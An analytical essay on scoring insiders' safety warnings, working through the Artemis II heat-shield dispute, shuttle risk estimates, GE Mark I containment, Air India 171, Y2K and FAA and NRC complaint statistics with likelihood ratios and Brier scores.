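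Camarda thought NASA should not launch. He had studied heat shields at NASA before becoming an astronaut, and Wise (2026), in *A Manned NASA Rocket Is About to Take Off for the Moon*, considered him the world's most qualified person on the subject. In 2005 he flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia broke up during re-entry, and led the inspection of the shuttle's heat shield. When the inspection revealed loose material between the tiles, he consulted two NASA engineers, one of whom urged an emergency spacewalk to deal with it. The crew fixed the problem and landed safely, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had left it alone.

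By 2026 he was 73 and retired, so he had less to lose than Pollard, but he also had less access to the evidence. NASA had turned down his offer to assemble a research team, and he made much of his case on social media.

Camarda's main objection was that NASA did not understand the physics of the cracking and therefore could not identify the worst case. Apollo's shields had held their Avcoat in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, which stopped cracks from spreading. Camarda argued that a crack in one of Orion's large blocks could travel much further. He also objected that NASA had not tried the new descent on an uncrewed flight, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) had made a related point about repairs to Orion in general, that NASA would struggle to ensure a change made astronauts safer unless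 it understood the side effects.

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and an expert on materials, also had doubts at first. NASA recruited him to review its investigation independently. He told Chang that Camarda was "100 per cent correct" that NASA had no physics-based model of the cracking, but he thought such a model was almost impossible to build.

Olivas was willing to accept a cruder method. NASA's engineers assumed that whenever part of a block reached a certain temperature, it would crack and lose a layer across its whole width. The resulting cavity would heat up faster and shed another layer. They simulated many possible descents, and in each one enough of the shield survived to protect the capsule. In a separate analysis, they removed an entire block and found that the titanium and carbon-fibre structure underneath would still keep the cabin intact.

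NASA didn't need to know exactly how cracks formed if those assumptions really were worse than anything that could happen. Camarda replied that nobody could know whether the assumptions were that pessimistic without understanding the cracks. Much of the dispute was about whether engineers can safely put an upper limit on a danger they cannot fully explain.

In January 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Olivas and Camarda to a day of technical presentations. According to Wise, NASA officials admitted there that they still did not fully understand the problem. Olivas left satisfied and messaged the mission's commander to say so. Camarda called the meeting "basically a setup" and said that NASA was repeating the flawed thinking behind Challenger and Columbia. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reported that two concerned former astronauts who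 attended such a meeting "appeared to accept" the decision to fly. If Camarda was one of them, his statements contradict that account.

Olivas told Chang that he had made himself available to any NASA employee who was afraid to object, and that none had approached him. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the contractor's own engineers had objected. Camarda was not the only critic outside the agency, however. Dan Rasky, a heat shield engineer who had retired from NASA in December, called the decision "reckless" and compared it to driving on while pieces came off a tyre. Even Olivas, in a January interview that KQ2 quoted, called the shield "deviant" and not one that NASA would want to give its astronauts.

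Camarda accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette" with the crew. He told Chang his hunch was that there was a 95% chance of a safe return, and he gave Wise a range of 1 in 20 to 1 in 50 for the risk. Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of 1 in 6, more than three times his highest estimate. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who shared his concerns, told Scientific American that the risk of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, but he too expected the mission to succeed.

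The capsule splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In an interview that night, Olivas praised the team that worked on the heat shield (CNN, 2026). The commander, Reid Wiseman, inspected the capsule soon afterwards and noticed "a little bit of char loss" near its edge, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*.

Later that month, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected and had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's independent safety panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying" in *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion’s Heat Shield* reports that Hill had led the board that reviewed NASA's investigation of the Artemis I damage, so he was partly assessing a decision he had helped to review.

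On 15 October, NASA (2026) published a fuller analysis. Engineers had counted nine spots where charred material was missing, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and the shield's performance matched their predictions. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that they were still taking samples for further tests. NASA has also adopted a more permeable form of Avcoat for Artemis III, in effect accepting that the old material needed replacing.

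### How little one safe flight proves

The landing did not settle the argument, because a risky mission can still succeed and Camarda himself had expected the crew to survive. Some reporters nevertheless treated it as settled. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* set Camarda's remark about Russian roulette beside NASA's first results and concluded that the agency's gamble appeared to have succeeded.

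We need a rival estimate to measure how much the safe landing counts against Camarda's. Suppose someone more confident had put the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000, which is an assumed figure, not NASA's. A safe landing then had a probability of 0.999 on the rival estimate and 0.95 on Camarda's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. Someone who thought before the landing that the two estimates were equally likely to be right should now give Camarda's a 48.7% chance instead of 50%.

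More safe flights would slowly strengthen the case against him. If every flight carried the same risk and the flights were independent, the combined ratio after n safe flights would be (0.999/0.95)ⁿ, which first passes 10 at n = 46.

| Estimated risk of disaster | Chance of one safe flight | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1 in 1,000 | Safe flights needed to reach 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (Pope's highest) | 80% | 1.25 | 11 |
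| 1 in 20 (Camarda's highest) | 95% | 1.05 | 46 |
| 1 in 50 (the lowest for both) | 98% | 1.02 | 120 |

Those flights won't happen, because NASA has changed the material. We will therefore never be able to check Camarda's estimate for this shield by counting safe landings.

Camarda estimated the probability of a disaster at 0.05, and the rival's estimate was 0.001. A disaster would therefore have been much stronger evidence, favouring his estimate by 50 to 1. He would probably then have joined Boisjoly among the famous precedents, even though his expertise, arguments and estimate would have been the same.

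The shield's condition is better evidence than the crew's survival because it tests whether NASA could predict what the shield would do. Before the landing, Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic (*Artemis II's last test*) that the shield might lose some char, but less than on Artemis I. As he predicted, it lost less, with about one-eleventh as many spots of missing char. This happened even though the new shield was less permeable, which suggests that changing the descent worked.

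Suppose an improvement this large had an 80% chance of occurring if NASA understood the problem well enough, and a 40% chance if it did not. These invented figures would give a likelihood ratio of 2 against Camarda, much more than the landing alone provides. But he feared a rare crack that would spread catastrophically, and a single good descent cannot show how rare such a crack would be.

It also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Before Camarda flew on the shuttle, it had failed on two of 113 launches, a rate of 1 in 56.5. The lower end of his range for Artemis II, 1 in 50, was close to that rate. Reasonable people could agree that the risk was 1 in 50 and still disagree about launching, especially if some thought a new heat shield was worth waiting for.

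### The shuttle, where there were enough flights to tell

The space shuttle is a better test of a stated risk, because it flew 135 times and NASA lost two crews. In an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman compared engineers' and managers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. *Reflections on safety* recounts that the engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and the managers at 1 in 100,000.

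We can ask how probable the final tally was under each estimate. For a risk p on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses in 135 independent flights is

C(135, 2) × p² × (1 − p)¹³³,

where C(135, 2) is the number of ways to choose two flights out of 135, which is 9,045. With the engineers' figure, the result is about 0.24. With the managers' figure, it is about 0.0000009. The tally was therefore about 260,000 times more probable if the engineers were right.

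Almost all of the evidence favouring the engineers' estimate of the risk (1 in 100) over the managers' (1 in 100,000) came from the two shuttle disasters. Before Challenger, the shuttle had completed 24 missions without losing a crew. That record was only about 1.27 times more probable on the managers' estimate than on the engineers', while the loss of the 25th mission was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' estimate. Feynman criticised NASA for treating earlier successes as evidence of safety when the seals were already behaving in ways their designers had not expected. His criticism is consistent with these figures, since the 24 successes did little to show which estimate was right.

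Feynman's appendix appeared after Challenger, so hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But their estimate still fits far better than the managers' if we count only the 110 missions after Challenger, one of which, Columbia, ended in disaster. The chance of exactly one loss in those missions is about 0.37 on the engineers' estimate and 0.0011 on the managers', a ratio of about 330 to 1.

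Both calculations also assume that every flight was equally dangerous, but NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so 1 in 100 is a good rough average rather than a precise measurement. The managers' figure was still too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The engineers' success is encouraging for people who trust insiders, but the managers were insiders too, and it took two disasters to make it so clear which group had the better estimate.

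### Scoring a warning that states a probability

Forecasters often score predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The safe landing counts as 0, so Camarda's 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and the rival's 0.1% scores 0.000001. Camarda did slightly worse than the rival and far better than someone who had no idea and said 50%, which would score 0.25. One event cannot show whether he was well calibrated, meaning whether the things he gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.

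We need many predictions to check whether warnings estimate risk accurately. Suppose twenty engineers each warn that a different mission has a 1 in 20 chance of ending in disaster, and all of them are right about the risk. On average, one mission will fail. Someone who judged each warning by its outcome would then count one engineer as vindicated and nineteen as apparently wrong, a precision of 5%. There is also a 36% chance that no mission fails, in which case all twenty accurate warnings would look like false alarms.

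A fairer way to judge warnings is to add up their stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of disasters. If twenty warnings add up to one expected disaster, then one disaster or none would fit well, but six would suggest that the engineers had underestimated the danger. The method needs independent cases, because twenty engineers warning about the same capsule would give us only one outcome.

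Precision works badly for a claim that an unlikely accident is too likely to accept, but better for a claim that a fault exists, because an inspector can check the part. Boisjoly's warning was unusual in containing both kinds of claim. Pollard complained that cables shared a tunnel, a fault that an inspector could verify, but he also predicted an accident without giving a number for the risk that anyone could score.

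Some AI insiders give numerical estimates. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. A safe decade would be only weak evidence against that estimate, since it would favor an estimate of 1 percent over one of exactly 10 percent by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to evaluate the estimate. More specific predictions about how AI systems will behave in the meantime would be easier to test, as the prediction about Orion's charring was.

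### Refuted, exaggerated or not followed by harm

When the predicted harm doesn't happen, that is good evidence of a false alarm only if the person who gave the warning had made the harm sound likely. Neither Pollard's warning nor Camarda's was clearly a false alarm as a whole.

The evidence refutes one reading of Pollard's best-known phrase, that a major accident was imminent, because a reactor that close to one would not have been expected to run into the 2020s. But people also use the expression "an accident waiting to happen" for hazards that may last for years, and the task group's findings do not establish that his narrower complaints were mistaken. Those complaints belong among the warnings not followed by harm. We can't say that a reactor accident has "not yet" followed them, because both reactors have closed.

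Camarda's remark about Russian roulette exaggerated the risk, which he himself put at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 50. Rasky's comparison with a damaged tyre was also unfair to NASA, which had changed the descent instead of carrying on as before. Pope's highest estimate, 1 in 5, looks doubtful now that the shield has come back in very good condition, although one flight is not enough to reject it. The plausibility of Camarda's range still depends mainly on the reasons people had before the launch, but NASA's success in predicting the damage also matters.

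The sceptics' case is therefore weaker than they first claimed. They are right that a warner's expertise, sincerity and sacrifice do not guarantee that a disaster will happen, and that well-qualified people can be forgotten when the disaster they warned of doesn't come. But to show that such people were wrong, sceptics need evidence about the danger itself, such as an inspection that found no fault or enough trials to rule out the stated risk. The claim most clearly refuted in these cases was a reassurance, the shuttle managers' estimate that the risk of failure was 1 in 100,000.

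## Warnings that came true late, in part, or were acted on in time

In 2010, none of the reactors that the four nuclear engineers had singled out in 1976 had suffered a major accident. By 2012, reporters were crediting three of the four with foresight. If each engineer counts as one warning, the group's precision rose from 0% to 75% in two years because of a tsunami in Japan, although the engineers' arguments had not changed.

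How often insiders are right depends partly on when we check and what we count as right. A harm can arrive decades late or in a way nobody described, and repairs can remove a danger before it hurts anyone.

### What the General Electric engineers claimed

General Electric sold the Mark I containment with its early boiling water reactors. The reactor sits inside a steel vessel, and large pipes connect this vessel to a ring-shaped tank half full of water. If a cooling pipe bursts, steam rushes into the water and condenses. That keeps the pressure down, so the containment can be smaller than one that has to hold all the steam.

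Dale Bridenbaugh was the manager responsible for the safety of the Mark I, according to *In Memoriam*, a tribute from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group he had worked with. He worried about the first moments after a pipe burst, when steam would push air ahead of it into the water, making the water surge and pound the tank. In a 2011 ABC News interview, which the blog alfredkewl (2011) reposted, he said the designers had not accounted for these forces, which "could tear the containment apart".

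The industry already knew about the problem when Bridenbaugh resigned. The NRC's *Mark I containment long-term program safety evaluation report* recounts that engineers found the forces while testing a later containment, the Mark III. An Iowa power company was keeping the regulator informed about the work that followed. *Mark I Containment Program Status Report* (Sandford, 1975) summarised progress up to 18 July 1975, more than six months before the resignations. Bridenbaugh disagreed with his employer about what to do in the meantime. He told the American news site Today in March 2011 that he had wanted some of the plants to shut down until the analysis was complete, and that General Electric and the power companies had refused.

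Even earlier, in September 1972, Steven Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had recommended that the United States stop licensing reactors with this kind of containment. According to *Boiling water reactors*, a page by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, his superior Joseph Hendrie essentially agreed but rejected the recommendation because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power". Hanauer made his case in an internal memo, and the three engineers who resigned in public got most of the later credit.

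Those three also told Congress, more broadly, that human error had repeatedly endangered plants whose designers had tried to allow for it. Their example was Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to the cables. By their account, which Guernica quoted in 2012, the fire "narrowly missed causing a meltdown of the core". One of their supporters, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, went further in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, a column he wrote before they testified, and called a nuclear catastrophe "likely".

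On 17 February 1976, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review the engineers' statements. In March, the NRC concluded that the engineers' concerns, like Pollard's, were getting "adequate consideration", but it did not say that they were unfounded.

By 1980, NRC staff had acknowledged in print that the original designers had not considered the forces in the water tank. The agency classed the matter as an unresolved safety issue. NRC's *Item A-6* records that its staff reviewed an analysis of each plant and accepted the changes the owners had to make to their equipment. Four technical questions were still open after 1980, and the staff returned to them in *Safety Evaluation Report, Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1982).

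An inquiry vindicated the complaint about the containment even though no accident had occurred. It did not settle whether the plants should have shut down while the work went on. They kept running and did not have that kind of accident.

The broader claim also gained support before Fukushima. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread the effects of a stuck valve, and part of the reactor's core melted. But another company had built that reactor, and the containment held.

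### What failed at Fukushima

Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had Mark I containments (Mosk, 2011). Three of the five were running on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. They shut down automatically, and diesel generators took over when the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment.

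A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and without power the operators could not keep the cores cool. Over the following hours and days, the fuel in all three reactors melted. The fuel's metal casing reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. Pressure in the containments exceeded what they were built for, gas leaked out, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings.

Bridenbaugh had worried about a violent surge within seconds of a burst pipe, but the containments at Fukushima failed slowly, from heat and pressure that nobody could relieve. He told Today that, to the best of his knowledge, the flaws he had identified had been dealt with at Daiichi at "a fairly significant expense". He blamed the disaster on the earthquake and tsunami, and also on the Mark I being "less forgiving" than some other containments.

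That last remark deserves some credit, because pressure builds faster in a small containment, which leaves operators less time. But other insiders had made the point more directly. Mosk quotes Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, telling an industry conference in 1986 that he did not have "the same warm feeling" about General Electric's containments as about larger ones. He urged plant owners to think seriously about whether they could cope with a severe accident. Three years later, the NRC encouraged American owners of Mark I reactors to fit stronger vents for releasing pressure. Fukushima had such vents too, but its crews struggled to open them without power. Denton's warning fits Fukushima better than the complaint about surging water does, but he kept his job and is on no list of famous whistleblowers.

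Some reporters made the engineers' warning look closer to the Fukushima disaster than it was. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* attributed the three resignations to the failings of "the Fukushima nuclear reactor". NBC Bay Area reported that the engineers had feared the reactor would be unstable in an earthquake, which matches the disaster much better than Bridenbaugh's own account does. Participants in Fischhoff's Nixon study also revised their memories to match events more closely once they knew what had happened.

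### The same warning scored in 1990, 2010 and 2012

By 1990, the NRC's files recorded a confirmed fault and a programme of repairs in response to the Mark I warning, but no disaster had occurred. Someone who judged the warning only by whether a disaster had followed would have been more confident by 2010 that it was a false alarm, while someone who relied on the files would have had no reason to change their assessment.

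The years without a meltdown were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Reactors at heart of Japanese nuclear crisis raised concerns*, 23 Mark I reactors were still operating in the United States in March 2011. If all of them had run since the resignations, they would have accumulated 805 reactor-years, though the true figure is a little lower because a few started later. None had a meltdown. If the yearly risk at each reactor had been 1 in 270, the chance of no meltdowns in 800 reactor-years would have been about 5%. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been 45%. The record therefore suggests that the risk was lower than 1 in 270, but it is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000.

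Someone looking for disasters in 2012 would have found three at once, all at Fukushima Daiichi. They had a single cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast and nearer the epicentre, also had Mark I containments, but it stood on higher ground, kept one of its power lines and shut down safely. Site height and power supply therefore explain more of what happened than containment type does.

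A warning without a date is also unlikely to be proved wrong. Between the resignations and Fukushima, the world's reactors ran for roughly 14,000 reactor-years (about 400 reactors for 35 years). If the yearly risk of a meltdown at each reactor was only 1 in 10,000, we should expect 1.4 meltdowns over that period, and the chance of at least one is about 75%. A critic who said in 1976 that there would be a meltdown somewhere, some day, would probably turn out to be right even if the risk were as low as the industry hoped. Fukushima is therefore much weaker evidence about the 1976 engineers than the headlines implied, because it supports the broad claim, which was likely to come true anyway, and did not test the narrow one.

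A fairer method is to set the scoring dates in advance, for example ten and thirty years after each warning, and use them for every case. By that rule, the General Electric engineers' warning would be scored at both dates as a confirmed fault that had not yet led to a Mark I disaster.

### Air India 171 and the complaints about the Boeing 787

Whistleblowers can also get credit before anyone knows the cause of an accident. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171 took off from Ahmedabad for London and crashed into a medical college hostel about half a minute later. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

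Boeing employees had complained for years about the 787, the type of aircraft that crashed. John Barnett, whom some AI campaigners cite, had reported metal shavings near wiring. Sam Salehpour, an engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that badly closed gaps between fuselage sections could make the aircraft wear out early. Salehpour's complaint does not describe an aircraft that loses power in both engines just after take-off, although it was easy to treat such complaints as warnings once the crash had happened. Barnett's concern about wiring is closer to the theory of an electrical failure, which many Indian pilots, some safety experts and "a few Boeing whistleblowers" support, according to The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026).

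The Foundation for Aviation Safety, a campaign group led by the former Boeing employee and whistleblower Ed Pierson, has argued most prominently for a link. On 12 January 2026, it sent a report to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026) describes its allegations that the aircraft had suffered system failures since the day it reached India in February 2014, including short circuits, smoke and, in January 2022, a fire in a power panel. The group said it had documents to prove this, but the newspaper could not verify them. Boeing declined to discuss the claims and deferred to the investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Boeing 787 had technical faults long before Ahmedabad crash* (2026).

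In November 2026, the broadcaster NDTV obtained photographs and pages from the aircraft's logbook that gave better evidence of the fire. According to its Hindi report, *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था*, the crew received an electrical alert while descending to Frankfurt and landed safely. A maintenance engineer cleared the fault messages and signed off the aircraft, then looked inside the panel and found a burnt power switch and burnt wiring. The airline reportedly replaced the panel in 2022.

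The Federation of Indian Pilots sent this material to the investigators and asked them to examine it. The federation wrote that it was not suggesting the fire "necessarily caused or contributed to" the crash, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*.

In July 2025, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported in its preliminary findings that both fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other, moments after take-off, and that the engines had lost their fuel. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied it. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) adds that the switches then went back to "run", too late to save the flight. The investigators did not establish why the switches had moved. The memory of the engines' control computers may help them tell whether someone moved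 the switches by hand or an electrical fault sent the signal.

Pilots accused the bureau of presuming that a pilot was guilty (The Telegraph India, *Air India crash whistleblower report cites past Boeing 787 electrical failures*). On the first anniversary of the crash, the bureau asked the public and the press to refrain from "premature conclusions" (Patel, *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review*, 2026). In July 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that it would file a draft final report in early October (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). On 18 November, its lawyer told the court only that the inquiry was near its end (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026). At the start of December, the final report still had no publication date (Eastern Eye, *Pilots' body says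 Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*, 2026).

Pierson's group has so far presented evidence of faults, but not that they caused the crash. It said it had analysed more than 2,000 reports of system failures, covering 18% of the world's 1,235 Boeing 787s. That is about 222 aircraft, with an average of about nine reports each. To know whether that is unusually high, we would need the same figure for other airliners over the same number of years.

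The group also found similar failures on 787s registered in the United States, Canada and Australia. None of those aircraft crashed, and no 787 had crashed fatally in 14 years of service before this one. Anyone who studies only this aircraft's logbook leaves out the 787s that had electrical faults and landed safely, just as the managers who discussed Challenger's seals left out the flights without damage. If most 787s have similar logbooks, this one does little to explain the crash.

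The claimed link has not been confirmed or ruled out, and the final report could still support an electrical cause. That would vindicate the people who argued for one after the crash, but not Salehpour's complaint about the fuselage. If the investigators conclude instead that a pilot moved the switches, the 2022 fire will still have been a real fault that deserved attention.

### Y2K and the prevention paradox

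The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the usual example of a warning that people acted on in time. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get minus 65.

Programmers noticed the Year 2000 computer problem long before it mattered. Robert Bemer, who had worked at IBM, published warnings about it in the 1970s, and the consultant Peter de Jager revived the subject in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Some forecasts had become much more dramatic by the late 1990s, when Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, with common estimates starting at about $300 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

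Many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm, while the programmers replied that nothing had happened because they had fixed the problem. This is another example of the preparedness paradox, also known as the prevention paradox.

There is good evidence that the repairs prevented some harmful failures. Testers set computer clocks forward, found programs that failed, and corrected them. Some faults that were missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Shops in Britain had trouble with card terminals a few days before the new year because the terminals checked ahead to dates in January.

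On the other side, the economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 paper, *The Y2K Scare*, that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared late or cheaply but came through about as well as those that spent the most. Many small firms and American schools also did little to prepare and did not suffer a wave of serious failures. Little went wrong during 1999 either, although many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year and their software was handling dates in the new century.

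Defenders of the spending can partly answer this by pointing out that some of the late starters relied less on old, custom-written programs. These countries also bought software that international suppliers had already repaired for more anxious customers, and they could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Comparing them with countries that made more of their own repairs therefore doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had made any. Three countries are also too few to prove much. If each had a 50% chance of serious disruption, all three would escape one time in eight, and more often if they shared the same repaired software.

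A better test would compare two similar banks with the same old programs, where only one bank had repaired them. But hardly any large bank was willing to leave its programs unrepaired.

Forecasts that the Y2K bug would cause a general breakdown look badly exaggerated. If unrepaired computers had been likely to bring down an economy, the places with the most of them should have had much more trouble than they did. The narrower warning, that programs with two-digit years would make serious mistakes, was correct. It is still unclear whether the world needed to spend $300 billion, or whether many organisations could have waited and fixed their less important systems as they failed.

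The prevention paradox is a good reason not to call every quiet outcome a false alarm, but it can also make a bad warning impossible to refute. Suppose a danger is real and the repairs have a 95% chance of preventing all harm. The chance of a quiet outcome is then 95%, compared with 100% if there was never any danger. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.05 in favour of no danger, so a quiet outcome barely helps us decide whether the danger was real, and it doesn't support the warning. If someone counts a disaster as proof that the warning was right, and the absence of one as proof that people listened, no outcome could count against their claim.

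We need evidence beyond the absence of a disaster to credit a warning with preventing one. Someone should have observed the fault before the repair, and the repair should have addressed that fault. It also helps a great deal if those who skipped the repair did worse. The worst faults that Y2K testers found pass the first two tests and sometimes the third. The Mark I modifications pass the first two, but the third can't be applied because no Mark I reactor has had the large pipe break that would produce the forces in question. A claim that a resignation frightened a company into being more cautious usually passes none of the tests, unless somebody can show what the company had been planning to do.

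### A scheme for scoring disputed warnings

We can give each warning several marks instead of a single verdict. The first four in the table below concern the harm. "Fault confirmed" means that a test or an inquiry, rather than an accident, revealed the fault, which is close to what regulators mean by a substantiated complaint. "Open" means that evidence has not yet settled the question, and some published lists of false alarms have a similar category.

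| | Mark I containment, 1976 | 787 faults and Air India 171 | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred | Yes, in 2011 | Yes, a crash | Scattered failures, no breakdown |
| Mechanism right | No: slow overheating, not a sudden surge | Unknown | Yes |
| Size right | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No, for forecasts of breakdown |
| Timing right | No date given | No date given | Yes |
| Fault confirmed without an accident | Yes, by 1980 | In part: the 2022 fire | Yes, in tests |
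| Prevented | Untested | No | In part |
| Open | Whether the repairs would have held | Cause of the crash | How much harm the repairs averted |

The Mark I column covers the engineers' technical complaint. Their broader claim about human error would score better on mechanism because of Three Mile Island. Scoring the claims separately keeps a success on one from counting toward the other.

The result depends heavily on the standard. If a warning counts as right only when the harm occurred at about the predicted size and by the predicted mechanism, the Mark I complaint fails on mechanism, the Y2K forecasts of breakdown fail on size, and Air India 171 is open. Precision is 0% if the open case goes against the critics and 33% if it goes in their favor. If it is enough for a test or an inquiry to confirm the fault, the Mark I and Y2K warnings both pass, and precision is between 67% and 100% if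 we treat the wider allegations about the 787 as open. These three cases are here because people dispute them, so neither range estimates how often insiders are right.

The appropriate standard depends on the decision. An inspector deciding whether to open a panel needs to know how often such complaints identify a real fault. A government considering whether to halt an industry also needs to know how often the predicted disaster follows, which a high rate of confirmed faults does not show.

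## How often insiders' safety complaints are upheld

Regulators log safety complaints when they arrive, before anyone knows whether they are right, so their records include the mistaken complaints that lists of famous whistleblowers leave out. We can use these records to work out how often investigators confirm what insiders report, although that is not quite the same as how often insiders are right. A complaint is substantiated if the investigating body confirms at least one of its claims.

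### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines and aircraft makers. Its Office of Audit and Evaluation takes safety complaints from aviation workers and the agency's own staff, and reports the number to Congress each year. Malone analysed these reports for the Seattle Times in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers* and counted 728 complaints from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 8.5% led to a finding of a violation, and the office dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding.

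Timing partly explains the low figure. The table shows the counts for three of the four years, from the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2020* (2021) and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal years 2021 (2022) and 2022 (2023). Each fiscal year begins the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Complaints | Investigated | Violation | No violation | Unresolved |
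|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 162 | 87 | 22 | 18 | 47 |
| 2021 | 146 | 57 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
| 2022 | 154 | 70 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Total | 462 | 214 | 49 | 62 | 103 |

The 49 violations were 11% of all complaints, 23% of those investigated and 44% of the investigations with a clear answer. Malone wrote that more than 90% of complaints "ended with no violation found", but 100 of the 462 complaints were still open when the FAA reported on them. Companies were dealing with another three through a voluntary disclosure programme. If every unresolved case led to a violation, 71% of investigated complaints would be upheld. Each annual table covers only that year's new complaints, so readers cannot see how older ones ended.

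Some of the complaints that the FAA did not investigate may also have been correct. It set aside 162 because they did not describe a violation, duplicated another complaint or repeated something it had already investigated, and a duplicate of a correct complaint is also correct. The office sent another 86 to a separate safety hotline. According to Walsh's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA objected to the Seattle Times analysis, saying that it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed and that its office is more independent than the article suggested. The hotline referrals may be part of what it had in mind.

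Ian Gregor, an FAA spokesman, told Malone that the agency also discards complaints that contain too little information and complaints it does not believe put the person's job at risk. The second test has no bearing on whether an aircraft is safe, though it may make sense for a programme that protects whistleblowers.

Subtracting the three years in the table from Malone's totals leaves about 266 complaints and 13 violations for 2023, a rate of 5%. Complaints rose by about 70% from the year before, while the number of violations hardly changed. The extra complaints may have been weaker, or investigators may not have finished reviewing them.

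Publicity can increase the number of complaints much more than that. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024, the FAA received 126 tips about Boeing by the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). As of June 2026, the agency's web page *Reports to Congress* (FAA) listed no whistleblower report later than the one for 2023, so the listed reports don't show whether a smaller share of those tips held up.

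### What aviation workers complain about

The FAA publishes a line or two about each case, and most describe a local breach of the rules. In 2020, it upheld a mechanic's report about bonding failures in aircraft fuel tanks and another about two air traffic controllers using mobile phones on duty. In 2021, it upheld a mechanic's complaint that someone had used his stamp to sign off work that nobody had done. That year's list also includes a pilot's complaint that an airline's senior vice president was "morally unfit" to hold a pilot's licence.

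An inspector can check a stamp or a fuel tank, so these complaints are much more like Pollard's observation that safety cables shared a tunnel than like a prediction that an industry is heading for disaster.

The FAA's test is whether someone broke "a regulation, order, or standard", so a dangerous practice that no rule forbids does not count as a violation. Boisjoly's warning might have failed this test, since Mulloy objected to a new launch rule, which implies that he thought the existing rules allowed the flight. The test can also make complaints look more serious than they are, because a company can break a paperwork rule without endangering anyone.

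Duplicates can also inflate the number of upheld complaints. Of the 15 violations in the FAA's 2022 report, four came from agency employees who made almost identical allegations, apparently about the same airline. Independent reports of the same fault make it more believable without adding to the number of faults. If we count those four as one, the share of decided cases upheld that year falls from 41% to 35%.

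### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a complaint an allegation, and each allegation usually contains one to three concerns. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors over the previous five years, and about 47% of concerns about other users of nuclear materials.

The higher figure is less informative about insiders. In several recent years, many of the materials allegations concerned products that contain radioactive material, such as gunsights and smoke detectors, partly because consumers had become more alert to online sales. A shopper can see such a product for sale on a website, and the NRC can check whether the seller has a licence.

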